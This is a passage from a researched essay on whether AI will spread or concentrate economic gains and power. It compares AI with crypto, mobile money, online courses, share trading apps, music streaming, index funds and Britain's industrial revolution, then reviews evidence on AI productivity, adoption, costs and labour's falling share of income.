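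A difficult course takes months of free time, a good connection and usually a decent schooling beforehand. These evidently mattered more than money, and people who had them could get more out of the free lectures. In a passage that Picciano quotes, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente concluded that MOOCs mostly supported "already educated learners" and that widening opportunity would need political movements as well as technology. They thought AI in education might follow the same pattern.

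Learners had no say in what happened to edX. In 2021 Harvard and MIT sold it for $800 million to 2U, a company that ran online degrees, and put the proceeds into an education non-profit. 2U filed for bankruptcy three years later.

### Commission-free share trading

Share trading apps are probably the closest of the six cases to crypto. The brokerage Robinhood set out to "democratize finance for all" by charging no commission on trades when other brokers charged around $5 to $10. Someone investing $50 a month could lose a tenth or more of it to those fees. In October 2019 the big American brokers dropped their commissions too, so people who never used Robinhood also gained from its competition.

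*Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2022), by Brad Barber, Xing Huang, Terrance Odean and Christopher Schwarz, examines how Robinhood's customers invested, using a website's record of how many of them held each share from May 2018 to August 2020. The shares that customers rushed to buy on a given day did about 4.7% worse than comparable investments over the next 20 trading days. Customers seemed to be buying whatever had caught their attention. The paper attributes part of this to the app's design, which showed everyone the shares whose prices had moved most that day.

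That finding covers sudden rushes and leaves out most of what customers owned. *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, by the economist Ivo Welch, used the same records and found that customers' combined holdings did well between mid-2018 and mid-2020. Customers mostly owned large, familiar companies, and they bought more during the crash of March 2020, just before prices recovered. Neither study had data on individual accounts, so many customers could have lost money even though the combined holdings did well.

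The evidence on options is worse for small investors. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date, and it often expires worthless. Svetlana Bryzgalova, Anna Pavlova and Taisiya Sikorskaya found that retail investors preferred cheap options with about a week to run, and lost money on average. The gap between the buying and selling price of these options averaged 12.6%, so someone who bought one and immediately sold it would lose about 12% of their money, even without paying commission.

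Some of that money goes to wholesalers, the trading firms that carry out retail investors' orders. Wholesalers pay brokers such as Robinhood to send them those orders, which lets the brokers offer commission-free trades. Bryzgalova and her co-authors found that nearly 90% of these payments came from three firms. In 2020 the SEC found that poor prices had cost Robinhood's customers $34 million more than they saved in commissions.

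Customers had little control either. In January 2021, when small investors were driving up the price of the retailer GameStop, Robinhood stopped them from buying more because it couldn't provide all the collateral that the market's clearing house required.

Customers of the same app could still get very different results. One who bought a cheap fund every month kept nearly all of the saving on commissions, while one who traded weekly options probably lost more than commissions had ever cost. Wider access made it easier to do either, and brokers earned more from the options trader.

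### Music streaming

In a 2004 *Wired* article, the magazine's editor, Chris Anderson, argued that the internet would move sales from a few hits to a "long tail" of obscure work. A record shop only has room for albums that sell well, but an online service can stock everything. Anderson expected that many small audiences would add up to a large market.

Anita Elberse, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested this in 2008 with data from Rhapsody, an early streaming service with more than a million tracks. The top 10% of tracks had 78% of the plays, and the top 1% had 32%. Elberse concluded that hits still dominated and advised companies to keep investing in them.

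Anderson replied that percentages were the wrong way to count. The top 1% of a million tracks is 10,000 tracks, about as many as a fair-sized shop could stock. By Elberse's own figures, 68% of plays were of tracks outside that group. This was a real gain in access for listeners, but less of one for musicians, because so many of them shared those plays.

Elberse's later book, *Blockbusters*, shows the trend more clearly. In 2007, 36 tracks each sold more than a million digital copies in the US, and together they made up 7% of all track sales. In 2011, 102 tracks did, and they made up 15%. Of the eight million tracks that sold at least one copy that year, 94% sold fewer than 100. Frey thinks Anderson and Elberse were both right, because the long tail grew and so did the biggest hits.

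A music streaming service typically puts around two-thirds of its revenue into a pool and divides it among tracks according to their share of all plays. Suppose two subscribers each add £7 to the pool. One plays a local band ten times, and the other plays a star 90 times. The band's tracks have a tenth of the plays, so they earn £1.40, even though one subscriber listened to nothing else. If each subscriber's money went only to the artists that person played, the band's tracks would earn £7. In either case, record companies and publishers take their shares before the musicians are paid.

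The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2022 that the top 0.4% of artists had more than 60% of streams. Anyone could release music, and the number of artists on streaming services had doubled in six years to about 400,000, but few could live on the income. A million streams a month earned an artist about £12,000 a year, and fewer than 1% of artists had that many. The price of a subscription had fallen by more than a fifth since 2009, after adjusting for inflation. The gains went mainly to listeners, a small number of very popular artists, and the three large record companies that own most of the music people play.

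### Index funds

Index funds, which gave many savers a share in the AI boom, also began with a promise to ordinary people. Vanguard's founder, John Bogle, launched the first one for the public in 1976. He argued that most professional stock pickers fail to beat the market after fees, so small savers would do better to own the whole market cheaply. The fund initially raised about $11 million of the $150 million he had hoped for.

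The promise held up well. By 2023 the average US index fund charged 0.05% a year, compared with 0.65% for funds whose managers choose shares, according to the Investment Company Institute, an industry body. Over 30 years, $10,000 earning 6% a year before fees grows to about $47,800 with a 0.65% fee and about $56,600 with a 0.05% fee. The saver gets an extra $8,800 without taking more risk or knowing anything about shares. A saver with $100,000 gets ten times as much, so lower fees don't make savings more equal.

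Vanguard's structure probably helped lower fees. Its funds own the management company, so it has no outside shareholders who want higher fees. Its rivals had to cut their prices to compete.

Index funds spread investment gains more widely but concentrated shareholder voting power, because a fund owns the shares it buys and its manager usually casts the votes. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held an average of 5.2% of each large American company in 1998 and 20.5% in 2017. Because many other shareholders don't vote, the three already cast about a quarter of the votes, and Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that this could reach about 40% within two decades. Bogle himself gave a similar warning shortly before he died in 2019.

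Bebchuk and Hirst also argue that the three managers have little reason to use this power well. Suppose one of them holds 8% of a $10 billion company and could raise its value by 1% by pressing for better management. Its savers would gain $8 million, but at a fee of 0.05%, the manager would earn only an extra $4,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for many hours of work. Lower fees weaken the incentive further. Bebchuk and Hirst therefore worry more that the managers will defer to company executives than that they will give orders. This danger differs from that of a crypto founder who outvotes everybody, but savers have very little say in either case.

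### Britain's industrial revolution

Nobody sold the spinning machine or the steam engine as a way to share power, but many people have since cited them as proof that new technology eventually makes everyone richer. Britain is the longest case here, and whether it supports that claim depends on which years you look at.

In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared output with wages. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s.

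| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

For 60 years, most of the gains went to owners. Wages then grew faster than output for the next 60 years. Over the whole period, output per worker rose about 2.8 times and wages 2.5 times. Workers eventually got most of their share, but a weaver born in 1780 would have died before then.

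Allen attributes the later rise in wages to investment. The new machines made capital scarce and profitable, and owners reinvested their profits. Once they had built enough factories and railways, each worker had more equipment, and wages rose. In his account, wages could rise without workers winning any political battle.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson disagree in *Power and Progress* (2023). In their view, early textile machines mainly replaced skilled workers, who could not vote and until 1824 could not legally form unions. Later technologies, such as railways, created many new kinds of work. Workers also organised, and Parliament extended the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that shared gains depend on the kind of technology people build and on whether workers have the power to claim part of the proceeds.

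The timing weakens the political half of that argument. On Allen's figures, wages began to catch up in the 1840s, more than 20 years before most working men in the towns could vote. But strikes, mass protests and factory laws came earlier and may have had some effect. Demand for labour and political power also grew at the same time for decades, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Others doubt that there was much of a pause. Gregory Clark's wage series shows earlier and faster growth than Allen's. Nicholas Crafts argued in 2022 that labour's share of national income changed little during the industrial revolution. Wages kept up with output when measured against the prices of what workers made, but workers spent their pay on food and rent, which did not become cheaper as cotton did. Crafts attributes much of the hardship to slow productivity growth, and he advises economists to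 look elsewhere for an example of machines reducing labour's share of income.

It is fairly clear that ordinary workers' living standards in Britain rose slowly for two generations and much faster afterwards. The causes are still disputed, so anyone who uses Britain to predict what AI will do to wages is taking a side in that dispute.

### When the gains spread

| Case | Access | Gains | Control |
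|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile money | Nearly every Kenyan household | Users, especially households headed by women; large profits for Safaricom | One company with 89% of accounts |
| Free university courses | Anyone online, but mostly people in richer places | Mainly people who were already well educated | Universities and platform owners |
| Commission-free trading | Many new small investors | Patient savers; wholesalers and brokers gained from frequent traders | Brokers and a few wholesalers |
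| Music streaming | Nearly all listeners and musicians | Listeners, top artists and record companies | A few services and three record companies |
| Index funds | Anyone with savings | Savers, in proportion to their savings | Three managers with about a quarter of the votes |
| British industrialisation | Cheaper goods and factory work | Mostly owners until about 1840, then workers too | Employers, until unions and voters gained power |

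Crypto's concentration of control looks typical of these technologies. None of them gave its users much say just because they used it. Where control did spread, as in Britain, or where the public could at least challenge a decision, as in Kenya, people relied on votes, unions or courts.

Crypto looks less typical in what ordinary users gained. Kenyans who sent money home and people who listened to music got something of value without having to resell it, whereas most buyers of $TRUMP could profit only by selling to a later buyer. Whether a product is useful apart from its resale price seems to best separate the cases where ordinary people gained from those where many lost. Share trading fits this pattern too, since funds that own profitable companies paid off for most patient savers, while weekly options usually did not.

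A low price also helps, but people may still lack the time or schooling to use a technology. M-PESA charged fees and spread widely, while university courses were free and mostly reached people who had both. This fits Toyama's theory. A technology seems to reach poorer people when using it requires only what they can already do.

Competition lowered prices for savers and investors. It did less for musicians, because competition between streaming services doesn't make any one song scarcer. M-PESA's customers shared in the gains even though Safaricom had very little competition, and they might have gained more if it had faced a stronger rival. Organised workers and voters matter most where a technology affects people as employees instead of customers, but Britain is the only case here that tests this properly.

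### How much six cases can prove

These six cases are not a random sample. They are famous and well studied, partly because their results surprised people. Replacing M-PESA with India's telecentres would have made it easier to argue that technology always serves the rich, while replacing the online courses with vaccines, electric light or the personal computer would have supported a more optimistic view. Either selection would still leave out technologies that failed before anyone studied them.

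Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of four conditions. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes 16 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. Index funds had useful returns, low costs and strong competition at once, so nobody can tell from that case alone which of the three mattered.

Even if all six technologies had ended with concentrated control, that would prove less than it seems to. If only 60% of all such technologies ended that way, six chosen at random would still all do so about one time in 21. The evidence is weaker still because these six were not chosen at random.

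The outcomes measured also differ between cases: consumption in Kenya, the odds of enrolling for the online courses, and, in part, share prices over 20 days for Robinhood. The results can also depend on when they are measured. Britain looks like a failure in 1840 but a success by 1900, much as bitcoin's buyers looked ruined in 2022 and rich in 2025. Kenya's main study stops seven years after M-PESA began.

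A fairer test would start with a list of every product that newspapers in, say, 1995 and 2005 described as opening something up to everyone, including the many that have since been forgotten. A researcher would decide in advance how to measure access, gains and control, then check each product 20 years later. Until someone does this, the six cases are better for refuting sweeping claims than for establishing a rule. M-PESA casts serious doubt on the idea that a tool controlled by one company can't help the poor, and online courses show that making something free doesn't guarantee equal use.

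## Who benefits from using AI

Someone who uses a chatbot to understand a letter from a hospital benefits whether or not they own shares in the company behind it. That benefit is the strongest reason to doubt that AI will repeat crypto's record. As with M-PESA, it doesn't depend on reselling anything, and far more people will use AI than will ever own a large stake in the companies that make it.

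AI could still increase inequality if its owners keep a large share of the benefit or if some users gain far more from it than others.

### How much users keep

Economists measure a buyer's gain as consumer surplus, which is the most a person would have paid for something minus what they paid. Suppose a translation app costs $20 a month. A shopkeeper who would have paid $200 has a surplus of $180, and a student who would have paid $25 has a surplus of $5. If a competitor forces the price down to $10, each gains another $10 at the company's expense.

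Consumer surplus reflects income as well as need. A family facing eviction may badly need legal advice but have only $15 to spend on it, so its measured surplus is tiny compared with that of a company that saves an hour of a lawyer's time.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators received about 2.2% of the benefit of new technology in American business between 1948 and 2001, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), NBER's summary of his paper. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices.

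The figure is low because innovators lose their advantage as patents expire and competitors copy the idea. Nordhaus estimated that they kept about 7% of the benefit in the first year, and that their profits then shrank by about a fifth each year. An invention worth $100 a year to society would earn its maker an extra $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. If we discount later years at about 9% a year, the maker ends up with 2.2% of the total benefit.

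Suppose AI produces $1 trillion of benefit, shared between 1,000 owners and 300 million users. If the owners keep 2.2%, they get $22 billion, or $22 million each. The users get $978 billion, or $3,260 each. Users as a group get nearly all of the benefit, but each owner gets almost 7,000 times as much as each user.

| Owners' share of the benefit | Each owner gains | Each user gains |
|---|---|---|
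| 2.2% | $22 million | $3,260 |
| 20% | $200 million | $2,667 |
| 50% | $500 million | $1,667 |

If the owners' share rises from 2.2% to 20%, the average user loses less than a fifth of their gain, but each owner gets nine times as much. So a fairly large increase in the owners' share might barely affect users' living standards but greatly change the balance of political influence. Owners can also give their gains to political causes, such as $22 million to a super PAC, while much of a user's $3,260 may be saved time and better advice rather than money.

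### Whether the estimate holds for AI

Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century and many industries. Weather forecasting relies on public knowledge, so forecasters can't keep much of the benefit of better forecasts, but a drug company with a strong patent may keep much of its drug's value.

There was some evidence that computer and internet companies kept an even smaller share of the benefit they created than average, because rivals could enter the market easily and information is easy to copy. Investors in the late 1990s seem to have expected the opposite. In one of Nordhaus's examples, these companies would have to capture 90% of the benefit they create for their value to rise by $6 trillion, which is close to the actual increase between 1995 and 2000. With his own estimates, the increase would have been $400 billion. Anyone who pays a high price for AI shares today may be making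 the same mistake.

AI has some of the same features. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones by a few months, and developers rarely lead on price and quality for long. If competitors removed half of an innovator's extra profits each year instead of a fifth, the innovator would keep only about 1% of the total benefit. But training costs and control of computing power could give AI companies more protection than most internet start-ups have. A developer that took half of the benefit in the first year and then lost only 5% of those profits a year would keep about 32%. Falling prices suggest that AI has been closer to the first case so far.

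The 2.2% also leaves out the normal return that investors expect from businesses with similar risks. AI companies and their suppliers have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, so even a normal return would give the companies' owners a very large sum.

### Early experiments favoured weaker workers

In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023), college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first without AI and then with it. Barr reports that AI cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. The people who had done worst without AI improved most. Noy and Zhang had a comparison group do both rounds without AI, to allow for the fact that people who do badly once often do better the next time by luck.

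Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,179 customer support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and novices resolved 30% more, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The quality of the most experienced agents' work fell slightly. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so it mostly gave novices what those agents already knew.

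*Who the Agent Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern at Boston Consulting Group, where consultants who started below average improved by 43% with GPT-4 and those who started above average improved by 17%. Gains of that size would raise scores of 60 and 100 to about 86 and 117, narrowing the gap from 40 points to 31.

These studies used early models, mostly on short tasks where the AI could supply a good answer. But on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those who didn't.

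Even simple tools didn't always favour weaker workers. In a study of entrepreneurs who got advice from AI, strong performers' revenue rose by about 15% and weak performers' revenue fell by about 8%, because only the more skilled could tell how to act on the advice. In a telemarketing company, AI found likely customers and staff then tried to sell to them. The best salespeople gained most, and weaker ones slowed down because the customers the AI passed on were harder to serve.

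In customer service, AI has continued to favour weaker workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment at Alibaba, found that the lowest-rated fifth of agents used AI about twice as much as the highest-rated fifth (39.3% versus 18.3%).

### Studies of agents favour people who know the task

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running tests, instead of just suggesting what to do. Most of the evidence on who benefits from agents comes from programming.

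Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied companies that used Cursor, a programming tool with AI built in. After Cursor made its agent the default, companies with access merged 39% more code each week than would otherwise have been expected, and how often they later undid it didn't change significantly. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. With the older autocomplete tools, less experienced developers had accepted more. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan or an explanation before any code, according to LeadDev. But they may accept more code because they give the agent clearer instructions or easier jobs, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean they gain more.

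Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of Claude Code, its programming agent, measured success more directly, across about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people. *Who the Agent Rewards* reports that sessions by users rated as novices met a strict standard of verified success about 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate and expert users. When the work ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for the others.

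Anthropic based the ratings on what people did in the session, such as how precisely they gave instructions and whether they caught mistakes, so a session that was going well might have made its user look more expert. The ratings measured knowledge of the task, not job or education. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert when automating the monthly accounts, and people in almost every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. An agent lets that accountant automate work without knowing how to program, even if it does little for somebody who doesn't understand accounts.

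*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) found that using AI significantly increased output only among senior developers, who made 6.2% more contributions at the average rate of use. The study used a program trained to recognise AI-written code, applied to more than 30 million contributions from about 160,000 developers. In the US, the newest developers used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced for 27%. The data ended in 2024, before most developers used agents. The study also didn't assess the quality of contributions, so early-career developers may have benefited in ways it couldn't detect.

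*Who the Agent Rewards* attributes the difference between the two groups of studies to who supplies the judgement. Novices gain most when the AI already has the right answer, while experts gain most when the user has to decide what to build and notice what went wrong. This explanation fits the studies well, but it implies that the pattern could change again as models get better at planning and at checking their own work.

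The two effects could also work against each other over a career. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* warns that AI may remove the conditions in which people build expertise. A junior worker who always accepts the AI's suggested reply may do well this year but lack the knowledge needed to direct an AI agent later.

Workers don't automatically keep the extra value they produce. A support agent who resolves 15% more problems may get a raise, but the employer could also keep the savings or cut prices for customers. The economists Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish administrative records to estimate that AI saved workers just 2.8% of their time on average. *Who the Agent Rewards* reports that they detected no change in pay or hours.

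### Who uses AI

Weaker workers can't benefit from using AI if they don't use it. In the US survey behind the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*, a quarter of workers had used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, for their job in the previous month. Use rose steeply with education in 2025:

| Education | Used AI at work in the past month | Said their employer encourages it |
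|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 10% | 8% |
| Some college or technical degree | 17% | 12% |
| Associate degree | 20% | 14% |
| Bachelor's degree | 34% | 27% |
| Graduate degree | 43% | 31% |

A gap in usage like this can outweigh the larger gains that novices made in the early experiments. Suppose AI makes a user with little education 30% more productive and a user with a graduate degree only 10% more productive. If 10% of the first group and 43% of the second use it, average productivity rises by 3% in the first group and 4.3% in the second. AI would then widen the gap between the two groups even though it narrows the gap among users.

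The type of job explains some of the difference, since chatbots can't do manual work such as bricklaying, but not all of it. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* found that 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about double what standard predictions implied, while only 16.8% of medical secretaries did, against a predicted 61%. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes held back people who handled sensitive records. The Federal Reserve found that 30% of employees with a lot of control over how they did their work used AI, compared with 20% of those with less.

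AI use is much wider if we include use outside work. More than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2025, according to a survey that Liu and Webber (2026) cite in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*. That figure includes anyone who had ever tried it, so it is a better measure of access than of benefit.

The Federal Reserve's table doesn't divide workers by income. Barr notes that higher-paid work tends to overlap more with what AI can do. *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that people in affluent areas use AI more. This difference doesn't prove that price keeps poorer people from using AI, because they may also have jobs where AI helps less.

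AI use also differs between countries. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions (small blocks of code) in the US at the end of 2024, 23% to 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. India had started late and was catching up fast. China and Russia were further behind, perhaps because OpenAI and Anthropic block users there. The study covered only programmers in six large countries, so it provides little evidence about the poorest ones.

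Language is another obstacle. The OECD notes that most models still lack support for many languages, and perform much worse in the non-English languages they do support than in English. A country without its own AI developers can still become more productive by using foreign models, but it will collect little of the profit from building them. Nordhaus's division between innovators and users therefore also applies to countries.

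### Why cheaper AI need not mean equal AI

The OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The index adjusts for quality, so it falls when a better model comes out at the old price, even if no one spends less. For someone who wants the same help they got in 2024, AI has become much cheaper.

People also started asking AI to do more. Developers charge by the AI token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. An agent uses many more AI tokens than a chatbot because it makes plans, reads files and checks results. If the price per AI token falls by 80%, a task that needs five times as many AI tokens costs the same as before, and one that needs 100 times as many is 20 times as expensive. The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI may therefore rise, especially for large users.

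The British writer James O'Malley pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and regularly uses up his allowance, after which it stops answering for hours or even days. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) says he can't really justify paying $100 a month for five times the allowance. That is $1,200 a year, or 4% of a $30,000 income but only 0.4% of a $300,000 income. He thinks this could become a serious inequality if everyone comes to rely on AI agents to manage their money or deal with the government.

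Using five times as many AI tokens probably doesn't bring five times the benefit. People tend to ask their most important questions first, so the first $20 they spend may help them more than the next $80. A cheap or free allowance could then give most people a large part of what AI can offer. It helps them less when they are competing with someone who spends the extra $80.

### Better off but still losing

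Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, uses the courts as an example. In eviction cases, landlords usually have lawyers and tenants usually don't, and the landlords win. Large law firms are now building their own AI systems, while people without lawyers are often unsure whether they may use AI in court at all.

AI can benefit a tenant, for example by helping them state their case more clearly, without giving them an advantage over the landlord. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength of both arguments, much as crypto miners share a prize in proportion to their computing power.

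| Effect of AI | Tenant's argument | Landlord's argument | Tenant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Makes both twice as strong | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Tenant's twice as strong, landlord's five times | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Tenant's four times as strong, landlord's 1.5 times | 4 | 6 | 40% |

In the third row, the tenant argues twice as well as before but is less than half as likely to win. The fourth row is possible if the landlord's lawyer already knew most of what AI could add.

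A real court is less of a contest than this. If a tenant learns from AI that the eviction notice was invalid, the judge should rule for the tenant however good the landlord's lawyer is. Frazier also cites a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors 75% of the time. If a tenant can get help of that quality cheaply, a landlord who spends 50 times as much may not get a much better argument. Frazier is more pessimistic because he doubts that tenants will have such help or know how to use it.

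Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some people have stronger AI models than others. The company set up a market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. In two of the market's four runs, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was more than a tenth of the price. One buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bike when the seller had Opus, but $38 when the seller had Haiku. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

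Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on the results. Here the model mattered more than the user's instructions, while the programming studies suggest the reverse. That is bad news for people on small budgets, who can learn to give better instructions but may not be able to afford a better model.

The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. These were small sums among friendly colleagues, and someone selling a house to a stranger might be more alert. But competition between AI companies can't protect customers who don't realise their agent is weak.

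If everyone had Opus, the price advantages would largely cancel out, because each extra dollar one side gets comes from the other. People would still benefit from finding buyers for bikes they don't want. So equal access matters most where people use AI against each other, while a basic service may be enough for someone learning French.

### Barr's two scenarios

Barr describes two ways these effects could combine, without predicting either. In the hopeful scenario, competition turns AI into a cheap commodity. Small businesses can use the best models, and millions of people get tutoring, coaching and programming help that once required wealth or a good mentor. Less experienced workers gain most, as they did in the early experiments. AI also changes jobs without eliminating them, much as spreadsheets took over basic calculations and made accountants more productive.

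In the other scenario, a few developers dominate, partly because they use their own AI to build better AI. Investment returns go mainly to the owners. Most other businesses have less access to the newest models, so their productivity grows more slowly, and their employees fall behind people at better-equipped firms. Workers who can afford the most advanced models outcompete those with basic ones.

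AI of any given quality may keep getting cheaper while the newest models and long hours of agent work remain expensive. A child from a poor family could then have a better tutor than almost any child had in 2020 and still lose a university place to a classmate with an even better one.

Barr expects the result to depend on education, competition, taxes and other policies as well as on the technology. He points out that workers who don't use AI will fall behind only if it makes other workers more productive. If AI mostly replaces people, the workers whose jobs it can't do will be better off.

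## What changes if AI replaces human work

Crypto moved wealth from some people to others but did not change how much wealthy people and politicians depend on other people. Someone who made a fortune from bitcoin still needs others to build their house, treat their illnesses and grow their food, and those people can ask for more money or turn the job down. The politicians whom the crypto industry helped to elect relied on taxpayers to fund the government, and on soldiers and officials to carry out its orders.

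AI might reduce the power people have because others need their work. If machines could build houses and treat illnesses, the machines' owners would need far fewer people, and most people would lose a source of power as well as an income.

### How more machines can help or hurt workers

Economists divide a country's income between labour, meaning workers' pay and benefits, and capital, meaning what people earn from owning things such as machines, buildings and shares. AI systems and data centres count as capital. In the standard model, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to

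(*K*/*L*)^((*s* − 1)/*s*),

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour, and *s* measures how easily capital can replace labour. If every taxi needs a driver, *s* is low. A firm with a hundred taxis and one driver gets almost nothing from the other 99 cars and would pay a lot for a second driver. If the taxis drive themselves, *s* is high, and the firm can keep adding cars without hiring anyone.

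Suppose capital gets 40% of income and labour gets 60%, a ratio of 0.67, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If *s* is 2, the exponent is ½, so the ratio rises tenfold to 6.7. Labour's share falls to 1/(1 + 6.7), or about 13%. If *s* is below 1, the exponent is negative and labour's share rises instead.

The formula comes from a fuller model in which output is

*Y* = (0.4*K*^((*s* − 1)/*s*) + 0.6*L*^((*s* − 1)/*s*))^(*s*/(*s* − 1)),

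with *K* and *L* both starting at 1. This also gives the effect on wages, assuming that competition makes employers pay workers what they add to output.

| How easily capital replaces labour (*s*) | Labour's share afterwards | Output compared with before | Wages compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 1.25 | 37% | 11 times | 6.6 times |
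| 2 | 13% | 21 times | 4.6 times |
| Perfect replacement | 1.5% | 41 times | No change |

When *s* is 2, wages rise to 4.6 times their old level and capital income rises to 46 times, so labour's share of income falls sharply. The economy would depend much less on workers than it does today, even though they would be much richer.

In a 2008 survey of the research, Robert Chirinko favoured a value of *s* between 0.4 and 0.6, while Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated it at about 1.25 in 2014. Both relied on data from decades when most machines needed people to run them, so neither estimate is a good guide to AI that could do a worker's whole job.

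The model also holds technology fixed, but AI can take over tasks that only people could do before. This can lower labour's share of output without any increase in capital, and wages can then fall. If labour's share dropped from 60% to 30%, output would have to double to keep total pay the same.

### What US workers receive

Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which cites the Commerce Department. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

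By another official measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, labor's share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 55.3% at the start of 2025 and between 60% and 66% for much of the period after the Second World War, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

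Only part of the income that workers don't receive goes to owners. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, point out that nearly 17% of gross income is spent on replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and about 10% goes to the government in taxes on production and company profits. Employees received 68.3% of the remaining income in the second quarter of 2026, which is below the 1970s level of about 75% but close to the 69% of the late 1940s. The AI boom may exaggerate the fall in workers' share of gross income, because data centres are full of chips that soon need replacing.

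DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, conclude that labour's share has made a "round trip". That conclusion depends on leaving out the self-employed, whose income fell from about 18% of the total to 9% as farming declined. They think most of this income is pay for work. If we count all of it as labour income, labour's share fell from about 87% in the late 1940s to 77% in 2026, and capital's rose from 13% to about 23%, which is a large increase but still far below half.

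Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, objects that shareholders haven't received most of the growth in profits either. Between early 2015 and early 2026, profits after tax grew by 113% and wages by 68%, but dividends and interest grew by only 52%, because companies kept much of the money to invest. Shareholders still own that money, though, and it can make their shares more valuable. It may also be a greater source of power than dividends, since company executives decide how to spend it.

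### How much of the fall comes from AI

Most of the fall in labour's share of US income came too early for AI to have caused it. Excluding farming, the share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. More than three-quarters of the 11-point drop since then had happened by the start of 2025. Karabarbounis found that labour's share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression in 2022, according to an abstract quoted in Jayakumar's *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026). ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year.

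Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the record low mostly to a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and investment (Roytburg, 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*). Other economists put more weight on workers' weaker bargaining power or on changes in how businesses record their income.

However, the drop in labour's share has sped up, from about a third of a percentage point a year between 2000 and the start of 2025 to two points a year over the next five quarters. AI may account for some of this, and *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) raises the possibility that AI will push the share down further. But five quarters is a short time for a figure that moves with inflation and profits, and nobody has shown how much of the recent drop AI caused.

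Figures on hiring are more suggestive. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US found that the country had 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 growth trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had stopped hiring new people but mostly weren't laying off existing staff, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

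In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job postings meant for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. We would expect this gap if AI were replacing junior staff. But the researchers note that the same industries may also have hired unusually heavily during the pandemic or suffered more from higher interest rates, so AI's part in the gap could be anything from small to substantial.

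### Why work gives people power

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a fall in the value of human work could concentrate power. Large projects usually need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Leaders have to pay these people and persuade them that the project is at least acceptable. Someone with a large enough AI workforce could carry out such a project without doing either.

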